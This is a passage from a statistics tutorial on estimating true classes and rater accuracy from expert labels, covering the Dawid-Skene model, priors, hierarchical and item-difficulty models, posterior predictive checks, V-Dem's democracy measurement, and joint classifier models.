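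Step 3, the last in the round, puts these numbers into the posterior formula. For a man whom only reader 2 flagged, the term for true thickening is 0.057 × 0.353 × 0.716 × 0.367, or about 0.0053. The term for no thickening is 0.943 × 0.984 × 0.0295 × 0.985, or about 0.027. His probability of true thickening is 0.0053/(0.0053 + 0.027), which is 16%.

Further rounds change the ranking of the readers:

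| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, reader 1 | 64.7% | 70.9% | 76.5% |
| Sensitivity, reader 2 | 71.6% | 67.8% | 64.4% |
| Sensitivity, reader 3 | 63.3% | 69.5% | 74.9% |
| False alarm rate, reader 1 | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| False alarm rate, reader 2 | 2.9% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| False alarm rate, reader 3 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

At first, reader 2 has the highest estimated sensitivity, because vote shares give partial credit for 59 cases that only reader 2 labeled positive. After one round, the model assigns those cases a lower probability of thickening, which lowers reader 2's estimated sensitivity and raises the estimated false alarm rate. These new estimates then lower the probability for those cases further. By the end, a positive label from reader 2 alone means a 6% chance of thickening, compared with 27% for one from reader 1 or reader 3 alone.

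Only about 90 men are estimated to be truly positive, so the standard errors on the sensitivities are between 11 and 17 percentage points. These errors are too large to establish that reader 2 misses more cases than the others. The difference in false alarms is better supported because it is based on about 1,600 men.

Dawid and Skene described EM as "slow but sure". No round can lower the likelihood, but the algorithm can stop at a local peak, where small changes don't help even though a better solution exists elsewhere. Analysts can reduce this risk by trying several starting points.

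### The mirror-image solution

One other solution always fits exactly as well. It swaps the names of the two classes, so the men the model classified as healthy become the ones with thickened pleura. The prevalence is then 94.6%. Reader 1's sensitivity falls to 1.1% and specificity to 23.5%, and the other two readers look just as bad. In this solution, the readers mostly flag the few men without the condition.

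The two terms in each man's contribution to the likelihood have changed places, but their sum is the same, so we could not tell the two solutions apart however many X-rays we added. With $K$ classes, there are $K!$ equivalent solutions, one for each ordering of the classes, so a four-category scale has 24.

Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, describe the raters in the mirror image as adversarial: they are more likely to be wrong than right, as if they knew the answer and gave the opposite. On the border between helpful and adversarial are raters whose labels have nothing to do with the item. Someone with 40% sensitivity and 60% specificity says yes to 40% of positive items and to 40% of negative ones, so the label carries no information. A rater is on the helpful side of this border if

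$$Se + Sp > 1.$$

Hui and Walter ruled out the mirror image by requiring this of the standard test only, while Han and colleagues' models require it of every rater. The choice matters if one rater has misread the instructions and reversed the codes for yes and no. A model that requires the condition only of a trusted rater can detect the reversal and use the reversed labels by swapping them back, but a model that requires it of every rater can't.

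Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues (2004), in *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data*, suggest several constraints for scales with more categories. One requires the correct label to be the most probable in each row of the confusion matrix. A stricter one, for ordered scales, also requires errors to become less likely the further they are from the true category. Such constraints can exclude good raters. On a yes-or-no question, the first constraint means that sensitivity and specificity must each exceed 50%. A cautious expert with 40% sensitivity and 99% specificity would fail, even though their "yes" is strong evidence.

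EM usually avoids the mirror image without a constraint because it starts from vote shares, which put it on the side where most raters are right. Methods that average over all plausible solutions need more care. Swartz and colleagues show that, for one rater and a yes-or-no question, an analyst who sets no constraint and treats all parameter values as equally plausible beforehand will get an average prevalence of exactly 50%, whatever the data. This happens because each plausible prevalence is averaged with its mirror image.

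All these remedies assume that the experts are, on the whole, better than chance. This is usually a safe assumption for radiologists, but it comes from knowledge about radiologists rather than from their labels. It is harder to determine whether labels alone can support the rest of the estimates.

### The anaesthetists' data

The example in the 1979 paper has more categories and far fewer items. Five anaesthetists read a standard form about each of 45 patients and rated the patient's fitness for a general anaesthetic from 1 to 4. Anaesthetist 1 rated all the forms three times, some weeks apart, so each patient has seven labels and there are 315 in all.

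Pullin and colleagues reanalysed these labels with a Bayesian version of the model. They estimated that 38% of patients belonged to category 1, 41% to category 2, 14% to category 3 and 8% to category 4. All five anaesthetists were fairly accurate, and their most common errors were off by one category. For example, when a patient was truly in category 1, anaesthetist 1 had an 86% chance of choosing that category, a 10% chance of choosing category 2, and about a 2% chance of choosing each of categories 3 and 4.

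Pullin and colleagues also fitted a simpler model, in which a rater who errs is equally likely to choose any of the wrong categories. In their results, the full model was better at predicting the labels of patients left out of the fitting, by 11.7 units of log probability with a standard error of 3.2, although they describe the simpler model as slightly preferable. We would expect the full model to predict better if most wrong labels are close to the correct category.

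For 40 of the 45 patients, the model gave one category a probability close to 100%. Patient 3 was an exception. Anaesthetist 1 chose 1, 1 and 2 on the three occasions, and the others chose 2, 1, 2 and 2. The model gave category 2 a probability of 60% and category 1 a probability of 40%.

The model treats three readings by one person as three independent pieces of evidence, and patient 12 shows why this is a weakness. Anaesthetist 1 chose category 2 all three times, while the other four chose 3, 3, 4 and 3. The model's best guess was category 2. If anaesthetist 1 had a settled but mistaken view of this patient's form, the model counted the same mistake three times. Dawid and Skene did not model the link between the repeated readings, and Pullin and colleagues followed them.

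### Why EM returns zeros and ones

The 1979 analysis, which used EM, produced much more certain results for the difficult patients. It gave a probability of 1.00 to category 2 for patient 3, and to category 4 for patient 36, whose seven labels were four 3s and three 4s. Swartz and colleagues call such results unrealistic.

The cause is a shortage of data. The model has 63 parameters, 3 for the prevalences and 12 for each anaesthetist, and 315 labels from which to estimate them. The rarer categories contain only a handful of patients, so many combinations of true class and label never occur. EM estimates probabilities by counting, so it assigns a probability of zero when it counts no cases.

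If a rater's confusion matrix contains a zero, a single label from that rater can rule out a class whatever the other raters said, because the posterior formula multiplies the raters' probabilities together. Anaesthetist 2's labels show how such a zero can arise. This anaesthetist gave a 4 to only three patients, numbers 2, 11 and 36. Suppose that EM moves towards putting all three in category 4. Anaesthetist 2 then appears never to give a 4 to patients in category 3, so the estimated probability of that error falls to zero. Since patient 36 received a 4 from anaesthetist 2, category 3 becomes impossible for patient 36, even though 3 was that patient's most common label. The estimate then stays at zero, because with patient 36 in category 4 there is still no example of the error.

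### How priors prevent it

A *prior* is a probability distribution that describes what an analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. The usual prior for a row of a confusion matrix is a Dirichlet distribution, which is defined over sets of probabilities that add up to one. It has roughly the same effect as adding imaginary labels to the real ones.

By default, Pullin and colleagues add eight imaginary labels to each row, 60% of them correct. On a four-category scale, this means 4.8 labels for the right category and about 1.07 for each wrong one. Suppose that category 3 has five patients and anaesthetist 2 gave none of them a 4. The estimated probability of that error is no longer 0/5 but

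$$\frac{0 + 1.07}{5 + 8} \approx 8\%.$$

A 4 from this anaesthetist is still evidence for category 4, but the colleagues' labels can now outweigh it. As real labels accumulate, the eight imaginary ones matter less.

Swartz and colleagues tried the same remedy on the anaesthetists' data. Their mildest prior was equivalent to adding ten imaginary labels per row, 83% of them correct. It changed the most probable category for patient 36 to category 3, with a probability of 96%. For patient 3, the probability of category 2 fell from certainty to 78%.

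Priors also influence the answer when data are limited. With the other priors that Swartz and colleagues tried, the probability of category 3 for patient 36 ranged from 60% to 98%. For patient 3, the probability of category 2 ranged from 43% to 89%, so the choice of prior determined which category was most probable. Seven labels are not enough to settle such cases, and an analyst should report how much the answer varies with the prior. The priors made little difference for patients on whom the raters nearly agreed.

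The same caution applies to prevalence estimates. Pullin and colleagues' default prior adds 12 imaginary patients, three per category, to the 45 real ones. Category 4 is the most probable category for only one real patient, patient 11, or about 2% of the 45. Most of the category's estimated 8% prevalence therefore comes from the prior. This would mislead someone who wants to know how many patients are unfit for surgery, though it hardly matters for studying the anaesthetists.

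Reporting only the single best-fitting set of parameters can also cause overconfidence. According to Stan's manual, finding the best fit under a flat prior gives the same answer as Dawid and Skene's EM, including the zeros. Statisticians can instead average over all parameter values that are reasonably consistent with the labels, by drawing thousands of samples from the posterior distribution. Pullin and colleagues fitted the anaesthetists' data both ways with the same prior. The broad conclusions matched, but the best-fit probabilities were closer to 0 and 1, so the researchers recommend averaging except for very large datasets.

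Setting the imaginary labels to a default of 60% accuracy is a guess about raters in general. An analyst who knows how a particular test or expert has performed before can give that rater its own prior. With enough raters, the analyst can instead estimate the prior from the dataset through *partial pooling*, which combines each rater's own record with the pattern of the whole group.

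## Hierarchical models of raters and items

The Dawid-Skene model gives every rater a separate confusion matrix. This suited the asbestos study, in which each radiologist read 1,692 X-rays, but many datasets include raters who labelled only a dozen items. The model also treats all items in a class as equally hard. Hierarchical models address both problems by treating raters, and sometimes items, as members of a population and estimating its distribution together with the model's other parameters.

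### Between one shared matrix and many separate ones

A case study from Stan compares three ways of analysing repeated yes-or-no trials, and all three apply to raters. *Complete pooling* treats the labels as if one person had given them all, and estimates a single confusion matrix. The estimate is stable, but it hides differences between careful and careless raters. *No pooling* estimates each rater's matrix from that rater's labels alone, so a rater with few labels can get an absurd estimate. *Partial pooling* falls between the two.

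Suppose a new rater has seen four truly positive items and labelled all four positive. The raw sensitivity is 100%. Taken literally, it would let a single "no" from this rater rule out the positive class, like the zeros in the anaesthetists' matrices. Now suppose that sensitivities in the rater's group average 80%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The distribution called Beta(8,2) describes such a group, and using it as a prior has the same effect as adding eight imaginary correct labels and two imaginary misses:

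$$\frac{8 + 4}{(8+2) + 4} = \frac{12}{14} \approx 86\%.$$

The same prior matters less for raters with longer records:

| Positive items labelled correctly | Raw sensitivity | Partially pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 100% | 86% |
| 2 of 4 | 50% | 71% |
| 40 of 40 | 100% | 96% |
| 20 of 40 | 50% | 56% |

For the anaesthetists' data, the analysts chose the number of imaginary labels themselves. A hierarchical model estimates that number from how much the raters differ. If the raters with long records all have sensitivities close to 80%, the group is probably uniform, and four correct labels are weak evidence that a newcomer differs from the rest. If the standard deviation across raters were 4 points instead of 12, the newcomer's estimated sensitivity would be 81%, and if it were 28 points, the estimate would be 96%. Pullin and colleagues point out that the two simpler methods are the extremes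 of this scale, since a spread of zero gives all raters the same matrix and an unlimited spread gives each rater a separate one.

In practice nobody knows which four items were truly positive, so the model works with expected counts, like those in the asbestos calculation.

### The hierarchical Dawid-Skene model

Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, give a version for any number of categories. The probabilities in a row of a confusion matrix must add up to one, which makes them awkward to pool directly. The model therefore pools scores, which can be any number, and converts them to probabilities afterwards. Let $s_{jkl}$ be rater $j$'s score for giving label $l$ to an item of true class $k$. Then

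$$\mu_{kl} \sim \text{Normal}(0,1), \qquad \omega_{kl} \sim \text{HalfNormal}(0,1), \qquad s_{jkl} \sim \text{Normal}(\mu_{kl}, \omega_{kl}),$$

$$\theta_{jkl} = \frac{e^{s_{jkl}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{jkm}}}.$$

Here $\mu_{kl}$ is the group's average score for that combination of class and label, and $\omega_{kl}$ is the spread of individual raters around it. (A half-normal distribution is a normal distribution restricted to positive values, since a spread can't be negative.) The last formula turns the scores into probabilities. On a four-category scale, a rater with a score of 2 for the correct label and 0 for each wrong one is right 71% of the time, because $e^2/(e^2 + 3) \approx 0.71$.

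The rest is the original model, with a flat prior on the prevalences, $\pi \sim \text{Dirichlet}(1,\dots,1)$.

Because each cell of the matrix has its own average and spread, the model pools information about particular mistakes as well as general skill. If most anaesthetists tend to put category 3 patients in category 2, the model predicts the same tendency for an anaesthetist who has seen only two category 3 patients.

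These priors are the same for correct and incorrect labels, so the mirror-image solutions remain. After fitting the model, Paun and colleagues used a small sample of items with known answers, such as five per class, to match the estimated classes to the true ones. Pullin and colleagues instead set the prior mean of $\mu_{kl}$ to 2 for correct labels, assuming that raters are mostly right.

Partial pooling helped most where data were scarce. On 177 questions about word meanings, Paun and colleagues hid some of each rater's labels and tested how well the models predicted them. The hierarchical model scored a log probability of −0.63 per item, compared with −1.19 for the model with separate matrices (closer to zero is better). It also did better on 800 pairs of sentences (−4.71 against −4.98), and the two models scored almost the same on the other two datasets.

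The assumption that raters form one population can also be wrong. One of those other datasets came from Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players classify phrases, for instance by whether they refer to something already mentioned. Half of the 294 players gave 13 labels or fewer, while the busiest gave 3,395. The model with separate matrices recovered 94% of the reference labels, but the hierarchical model recovered only 89%. Paun and colleagues explain that a handful of very good players had produced most of the labels and many much weaker players had produced the rest. A bell curve fitted to all the players is centred on an ability level that few of them have, and it pulls the estimates for both groups towards that centre. They suggest a prior with more than one peak for such cases.

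### Adding item difficulty

In the plain Dawid-Skene model, a radiologist with 76% sensitivity has a 76% chance of recognising any area of thickening, whether it is faint or large and dense. Educational testers have long used models without this limitation. In the Rasch model, a student's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. But testers have an answer key, while a model of raters must also infer the correct answers.

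Han and colleagues combine the two traditions for yes-or-no labels. In their model, the probability that rater $j$ labels item $i$ correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \lambda_i + (1-\lambda_i)\,\text{logit}^{-1}\!\big(\delta_i(\alpha_j - \beta_i)\big), \qquad \text{logit}^{-1}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The rater's ability, $\alpha_j$, has one value for truly positive items and another for truly negative ones, so the model still distinguishes sensitivity from specificity. Each item has three properties.

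*Difficulty*, $\beta_i$, is on the same scale as ability. If we ignore guessing and set $\delta_i$ to 1, a rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item of average difficulty (0), 50% of the time on an item with a difficulty of 2, and 12% of the time on one with a difficulty of 4. The last item is misleading, since the rater would do better by tossing a coin. It might be an early cancer that looks exactly like a harmless mole.

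*Discrimination*, $\delta_i$, controls how sharply the item separates able raters from weak ones:

| Ability minus difficulty | $\delta = 0.3$ | $\delta = 1$ | $\delta = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 57% | 73% | 95% |
| −1 | 43% | 27% | 5% |

Examiners look for questions like those in the right-hand column. Researchers who label naturally occurring material can't choose their items this way, so Han and colleagues expect many items with low discrimination, such as a badly blurred X-ray in which a skilled rater can see little more than an unskilled one.

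*Guessing*, $\lambda_i$, is the chance that a rater arrives at the right label without recognising anything, so it sets a floor on the rater's accuracy. If $\lambda_i$ is 0.5, the rater who was right 12% of the time on the hardest item is now right 56% of the time, because half of all attempts succeed by luck and 12% of the rest succeed by recognition.

Setting every difficulty to 0, every discrimination to 1 and every guessing probability to 0 recovers the Dawid-Skene model. With more than two categories, one number is not enough to describe an item's difficulty. Raters may mistake a border collie in a photograph for one similar breed, while a blurred photograph may spread their answers across all breeds. Paun and colleagues therefore give each item a separate adjustment for every label and subtract these adjustments from the rater's scores before converting the results to probabilities.

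Item effects need a lot of data because each item adds parameters that only its own few labels inform directly. Paun and colleagues could not fit the models with item difficulty to the Phrase Detectives data, where the median item had seven labels. Item effects also make agreement between raters harder to interpret. If five raters all label an X-ray negative, it may be an easy negative or a positive so misleading that all five missed it. The prior on difficulty makes the second explanation improbable, but the five labels cannot rule it out.

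A model that includes both ability and difficulty may still be too simple, since a rater can be strict on one criterion and lenient on another. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) lets a rater's severity vary by criterion. In its data, two raters were clearly stricter than the others about whether a candidate had confirmed the necessary information for each disease, but one of them was not similarly strict on the other criteria.

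### Checking a model against the votes

With so many possible models, an analyst needs a way to tell whether one is adequate, and usually has no true classes to compare it with. A *posterior predictive check* uses the labels themselves:

1. Fit the model, and draw a plausible set of parameters from the posterior distribution.
2. Use those parameters to simulate a complete set of labels, with the same raters and items as the real one.
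3. Calculate some summary of the simulated labels, such as the number of items with exactly three positive votes.
4. Repeat many times, and see where the real dataset's value falls among the simulated ones.

If $y$ is the real dataset, $y^{\text{rep}}$ a simulated one and $s$ the summary, the usual measure is

$$p = P\big(s(y^{\text{rep}}) \geq s(y) \mid y\big).$$

A value near 0.5 means the observed data look typical of what the model produces. A value near 0 or 1 means the model rarely produces such data.

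Han and colleagues applied such checks to a well-known dataset in which five dentists each read the same roughly 4,000 X-rays for signs of tooth decay. Pullin and colleagues fitted the plain Dawid-Skene model to these data and estimated that the fifth dentist detected 91% of decayed teeth but also raised a false alarm on 31% of healthy ones. The other four detected between 41% and 71% of decayed teeth and raised false alarms on 1% to 10% of healthy ones. All five called 1,880 teeth healthy, and on another 789 only the fifth dentist saw decay. With those error rates, one "yes" from the fifth dentist and four "no"s from the others cut the odds of decay about eightfold, so under the model nearly all of the 789 are healthy.

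The plain model passed a check on the number of positive votes from each dentist (p = 0.46). This is an easy test, because each dentist's sensitivity and specificity can adjust to match the totals. The model failed a check on the number of positive votes for each tooth (p < 0.001), predicting too many teeth with an intermediate number of positive votes and too few on which the dentists agreed.

Differences in difficulty would produce this pattern. Suppose five raters each recognise 80% of positive items. In one collection, every item is equally hard. In another, half the items are easy, with a 99% chance of a correct label, and half are hard, with a 61% chance. The votes would then be distributed as follows:

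| Positive votes out of five | All items equally hard | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 5.1% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 20.5% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 41.0% | 15.9% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 51.8% |

The raters have the same average accuracy in both columns, but the mixed collection has far more unanimous items. It also has nearly six times as many positive items that at least four raters miss. A model that assumes equal difficulty would wrongly classify those items as clear negatives.

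When Han and colleagues added item difficulty to the model of the dentists, it passed both checks (p = 0.47 for dentists and 0.22 for teeth). They count two larger models as passing too, although the one with difficulty, discrimination and guessing had a p-value of only 0.01 for teeth. However, no version reproduced the votes per item well on a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by online workers.

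Another common test, predicting labels left out of the fitting, can favour a different model. On the dental data, adding difficulty improved the log score from −8,750 to −8,699. A model with difficulty and discrimination, but only one accuracy per dentist instead of separate sensitivity and specificity, scored much better, at −8,193. However, it failed the check on votes per tooth, so an analyst who relied on prediction alone would choose a model that misrepresents how often the dentists agree.

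A posterior predictive check is also limited by the summary it uses. Pullin and colleagues checked the model of the anaesthetists' labels by comparing the overall share of category 2 labels, and the real value fell near the middle of the simulated ones. The model therefore reproduced that share well, but this check could not have revealed a problem like the one in the dental data.

### How V-Dem measures democracy

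The largest working example of these ideas is Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, a project based at the University of Gothenburg. More than 4,200 country experts answer its questions about political institutions, usually with about five experts per country and year. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project combines their answers on more than 200 variables.

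One question is whether citizens are free from political killings by the state. Experts answer on an ordered scale from 0 to 4, where 0 means the authorities do not respect this freedom and killings are systematic, 1 to 3 mean it is "weakly", "somewhat" or "mostly" respected, and 4 means it is fully respected and there are no such killings. Governments often conceal these killings, so experts can't look up the answer, and no reference standard exists.

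The Dawid-Skene model would sort each country-year into one of five true classes. V-Dem instead assumes that freedom from political killings varies continuously. If $z_{ct}$ is its true level in country $c$ at time $t$, expert $r$ perceives

$$\tilde{y}_{ctr} = z_{ct} + e_{ctr}, \qquad e_{ctr} \sim \text{Normal}(0, \sigma_r),$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the typical size of that expert's errors. The expert then has to express this perception as one of the five answers. Each expert has four thresholds, $\tau_{r,1}$ to $\tau_{r,4}$, which divide the scale into five ranges, and gives the answer whose range contains the perception. If we number the answers from 1 to 5 and let the outer ranges extend to infinity, the probability of answer $k$ is

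$$P(y_{ctr} = k) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_{r,k} - z_{ct}}{\sigma_r}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_{r,k-1} - z_{ct}}{\sigma_r}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The thresholds matter because, as Pemstein and colleagues put it, Mary's "somewhat" may be Bob's "mostly". Suppose a country's true level is 0.5, and both experts have a typical error of 0.5. Mary answers "mostly" or higher only when she perceives a level above 0.8, while Bob does so above 0.2. Mary then has a 27% chance of answering "mostly" or higher and Bob has 73%, although they perceive the country equally well. Conversely, five experts who all answer "mostly" may have quite different situations in mind.

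Standards can also differ between whole groups of experts. V-Dem has separate experts for the period before 1900, and they also rated the years from 1900 to 1920 so that the project could compare them with its other experts. Many of the historical experts gave higher scores than the other experts did for those years, probably because they judged by the standards of a harsher century.

### What reliability means in the model

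An expert with a smaller $\sigma_r$ has more influence on the estimate, and V-Dem calls $1/\sigma_r$ the expert's reliability. The model requires this reliability to be positive, which assumes that every expert knows which end of the scale is which. Like the better-than-chance condition, this assumption rules out mirror-image solutions.

With no reference standard, reliability can only reflect agreement. *What Makes Experts Reliable?* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the degree to which an expert avoids diverging at random from others who rated the same cases. An expert who always rates one category higher than colleagues is just as reliable as they are, because the thresholds account for the difference. However, an expert who correctly notices something the others miss will look unreliable.

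This could disadvantage a minority viewpoint. Most V-Dem experts are men, so if women see some aspect of politics differently, the model might give their ratings less weight. Marquardt and colleagues tested this on six variables and concluded that the model does not wrongly penalise women, since the differences were mostly small and inconsistent. However, women's reliability was 0.24 lower on whether leaders give reasoned justifications for their decisions, compared with a standard deviation of 0.80 among all ratings, and 0.12 lower on harassment of journalists. The intervals for both differences excluded zero.

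Confident experts and those who changed their ratings more over time tended to have higher reliability scores. Experts who considered Sweden undemocratic or North Korea democratic had lower scores on four of the six variables. These patterns suggest that reliability is related to expertise, but they can't show that the more reliable experts are right.

Long runs of identical ratings could inflate estimates of reliability. V-Dem's website lets an expert drag one answer across decades, so sixty matching annual ratings of a stable country may represent a single judgment by each expert. V-Dem therefore merges any stretch of years in which no expert changes a rating into one observation. Pemstein and colleagues think this is probably too cautious, but they would rather have intervals that are too wide than too narrow. Dawid and Skene faced a similar problem with repeated ratings, because one anaesthetist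 read every form three times.

### Comparing countries that share few experts

Most experts rate only one country. If five experts on the same country all give low scores, the country may be in a bad state or the experts may be strict, and their ratings alone do not show which. Comparing different years within a country is easier because its experts usually rate the same long run of years.

To link countries, V-Dem asks some experts to rate a second country over a long period and others to rate several countries for a single year. Since 2016, it has also asked experts to rate *anchoring vignettes*, which are short descriptions of imaginary countries. Everyone can rate a vignette without special knowledge, so differences in the answers reveal differences in thresholds. In 2018, V-Dem replaced the worst-performing vignettes, about a fifth of the total, after experts had ranked them inconsistently.

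Partial pooling applies this information to experts who supplied none of it. The model draws each expert's thresholds from a distribution centred on the average for experts on the same country, and draws the country averages from a distribution centred on a world average. An expert who has rated only present-day Switzerland has probably never used the lowest categories, so the model assumes that this expert would use them roughly as similar experts do.

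The modellers choose how strongly the thresholds cluster. They set the spread at 0.2 for both layers, on a scale where the true levels have a prior standard deviation of 1, and they call this value somewhat arbitrary. A larger value would let experts' standards differ more, but there are too few links between countries to support one. For most variables, between one and three countries have no links to the rest.

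### When a prior overrules unanimous experts

The model also needs a prior for the true levels. The conventional choice is a normal distribution centred on zero, the middle of the scale, for every country and year. Pemstein and colleagues found that this gave strange results for the Netherlands. In 2013 and 2014, all the Dutch raters agreed for the first time that the country was completely free of political killings, yet its estimate fell.

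An answer in the top category shows that an expert's perception was above the highest threshold, but not how far above, so the prior strongly influences the estimate. Suppose the top category starts at 1 for every expert, and each has a typical error of 0.5. With a prior centred on zero, five top ratings give an estimate of about 1.85, but two give only 1.55. A country's estimate can therefore fall simply because some of its experts have stopped taking part. The Netherlands lost experts at this time, which may have contributed to its fall.

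V-Dem solved this by centring the prior for each country-year on the experts' average rating, weighted by how confident they said they were. With a prior centred on 2 in the example, five top ratings give 2.5 and two give 2.4, so losing experts matters much less. This method uses the ratings twice, once to set the prior and once as data, which strict Bayesian practice avoids. V-Dem limits the effect by keeping the prior equally wide however closely the experts agree. With this prior, 2013–14 became the best period in the Dutch series.

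A more ambitious prior failed badly. Because political institutions usually change slowly, Pemstein and colleagues tried two ways of using neighbouring years to inform each year's estimate. One gave each year a prior centred on the previous year's level, with a standard deviation of 1. The other started from the year with the best links to other countries and worked outwards.

Every rater had put Germany in the lowest category for political killings during the Holocaust, but the smoothed models gave those years substantially higher scores than the raters had intended, because Germany's high scores after the war pulled them upwards. If the prior gives a year's change a standard deviation of 1, a jump of 4 points should happen about once in 16,000 years. A change spread over several years is more probable under this prior, so the model raises the estimates before the jump and lowers those after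 it. The models did report great uncertainty about the Holocaust years, but the central estimates were still wrong.

The researchers tried loosening the prior wherever the average rating changed sharply. This helped somewhat, but it required an arbitrary cut-off for a sharp change and weakened the links that made countries comparable. Scores also drifted up or down during years in which no expert had changed a rating. In countries with few experts and generally low scores, a year in the lowest category could lower the scores for preceding years, even when those years had higher ratings. The researchers called these errors "death spirals".

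V-Dem abandoned smoothing. In the released model, Germany's estimate is well below the lowest threshold during the Holocaust and above the highest threshold for the last several decades.

Overruling raters can be justified. In the earlier example of two weak raters and one strong one, the model rejected the majority because of evidence about how often each rater was wrong. Even unanimous raters can share a mistake, as the eight German pathologists may have done. But nothing in the record of V-Dem's experts cast doubt on their ratings of the Holocaust. The smoothed models overruled them solely because of an assumption that neighbouring years are alike. That assumption is least reliable during war, revolution and genocide, which are often the periods researchers most want to study.

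V-Dem's researchers recognised the error because they knew what had happened in Germany. They would have been much less likely to notice a similar error about judicial independence in a small country in the 1920s. A simple safeguard is to list every item on which the raters were unanimous but the model's best estimate falls in a different category, and look for a reason in each case. If the only reason is the prior, the analyst should change the prior.

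## Pooling labelled and unlabelled records in one model

The models described so far use only the readers' labels, not the X-ray itself. But the size and density of a shadow are also evidence about the true class, and a computer can measure them on X-rays that no expert has read. Statisticians call such measurements *features*. A model that includes them can learn more from the experts' labels and, under some conditions, can also learn from records that have no labels.

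### A classifier in place of the prevalence

In the Dawid-Skene model, every item starts with the same probability of being positive, the prevalence. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, let this starting probability depend on the item's features. They were developing programs that judge whether a suspicious region in a medical image is cancer. Usually only a biopsy can determine this, and biopsies are expensive and invasive, so developers often train such programs on several radiologists' opinions.

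If $x_i$ is the list of features of item $i$ and $w$ is a list of weights, the starting probability is

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w^\top x_i}},$$

which is an ordinary logistic regression. The radiologists' labels then update it. Let $a_i$ be the probability of the labels that item $i$ received if it is truly positive, and $b_i$ their probability if it is truly negative. Dawid and Skene's formula for the posterior probability that the item is positive stays the same, with $p_i$ in place of the prevalence:

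$$\mu_i = \frac{a_i\, p_i}{a_i\, p_i + b_i\,(1-p_i)}.$$

Suppose a radiologist with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity calls a region cancer, and another with 57% sensitivity and 62% specificity disagrees. If the chance of cancer based on the features alone is 30%, the two labels raise it to 84%, but if it is 2%, they raise it to only 20%.

The weights $w$ are unknown too, so Raykar and colleagues add one step to each round of the EM algorithm. After estimating the raters' sensitivity and specificity from the current values of $\mu_i$, they fit the logistic regression to the same values. A region with $\mu_i = 0.8$ counts as 0.8 of a positive example and 0.2 of a negative one. They then recalculate every $\mu_i$ with the formula above and start the next round.

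The extra step lets the model also use the features to assess the raters. A radiologist who often calls a region cancer when both the image and the other readers suggest otherwise will get a lower estimated specificity.

Raykar and colleagues tested the method on images whose true labels were known from biopsies. The scores below are areas under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive above a randomly chosen negative. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

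| Source of the radiologists' labels | Classifier trained on biopsies | Joint model | Classifier trained on majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated: 2 experts, 3 novices | 0.915 | 0.913 | 0.882 |
| Simulated: 1 expert, 7 novices | 0.915 | 0.906 | 0.884 |
| Real: 4 radiologists, 75 breast lesions | 0.909 | 0.879 | 0.828 |

In the simulations, the joint model did almost as well without biopsies as a classifier trained on them. But the simulations favour the joint model, because the simulated radiologists made errors exactly as it assumes. The last row is more realistic but uses only 75 lesions. On those lesions, the joint model's estimates of the true classes were barely better than the majority vote (0.944 against 0.937), so most of the benefit was in the classifier.

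In another simulation, estimating everything together also beat estimating the true classes first and then training a classifier on them (0.905 against 0.884). However, the joint method assumes that a radiologist's errors are independent of the features once the true class is known, although both the radiologist and the classifier depend on the same image. If a harmless cyst looks enough like a tumour to mislead both, the model counts that one appearance as two pieces of evidence.

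### When an unlabelled record carries information

It may seem that this model could also learn from the thousands of images that no radiologist has read, but it can't. Each item contributes the term $a_i p_i + b_i(1-p_i)$ to the likelihood. If nobody labelled the item, there are no labels whose probability depends on the class, so $a_i$ and $b_i$ both equal 1 and the term becomes

$$p_i + (1-p_i) = 1.$$

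This is true for every choice of weights, so the unread image only multiplies the likelihood by 1 and has no effect on the fit. The fitted model can still estimate the probability that the image shows cancer.

The plain Dawid-Skene model behaves the same way, because a record with no labels contributes a factor of $\pi + (1-\pi) = 1$ to the likelihood. If we assume that two hospitals share a prevalence, labels from one inform predictions at the other, but a record with neither labels nor features still adds no information about that prevalence. A record adds information only if the model gives something observed about it, such as a single rater's label, a probability that depends on the unknown parameters.

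Features can also play this role if the model describes how they arise. A *discriminative* model, such as logistic regression, gives only the probability of the class for known features. A *generative* model also gives the probability of the features within each class. If $f_1(x)$ and $f_0(x)$ are the probabilities of features $x$ among positives and negatives, an unlabelled record contributes

$$\pi f_1(x) + (1-\pi) f_0(x),$$

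which does depend on the parameters. *Generative vs. Discriminative modeling under the lens of uncertainty quantification* (2024) derives the same contrast for Bayesian models in general.

For a small example, suppose software checks every X-ray for a dark patch, which appears in 80% of truly positive X-rays and 10% of negative ones. The probability of finding a patch on an unread X-ray is $0.8\pi + 0.1(1-\pi)$, so it depends on the prevalence:

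| Unread X-ray | Probability if $\pi$ = 10% | Probability if $\pi$ = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 17% | 31% |
| No patch | 83% | 69% |

One X-ray with a patch is weak evidence for the higher prevalence, but ten thousand unread X-rays together are strong evidence about the prevalence. If 24% of them have a patch, solving $0.8\pi + 0.1(1-\pi) = 0.24$ gives a prevalence of 20%.

In practice, nobody knows the patch rates in advance. Suppose an expert who is always right reads a random 100 X-rays and finds 20 positive. These labels alone give an estimated prevalence of 20%, with a 95% interval of about ±7.8 percentage points. If we also use the labels to estimate the patch rates and add the 10,000 unread X-rays, the interval narrows to about ±5.9 points. If the patch rates were known exactly, the unread X-rays would give ±1.2 points by themselves. The small number of labelled X-rays therefore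 limits the analysis, because the patch rates have to be estimated from them.

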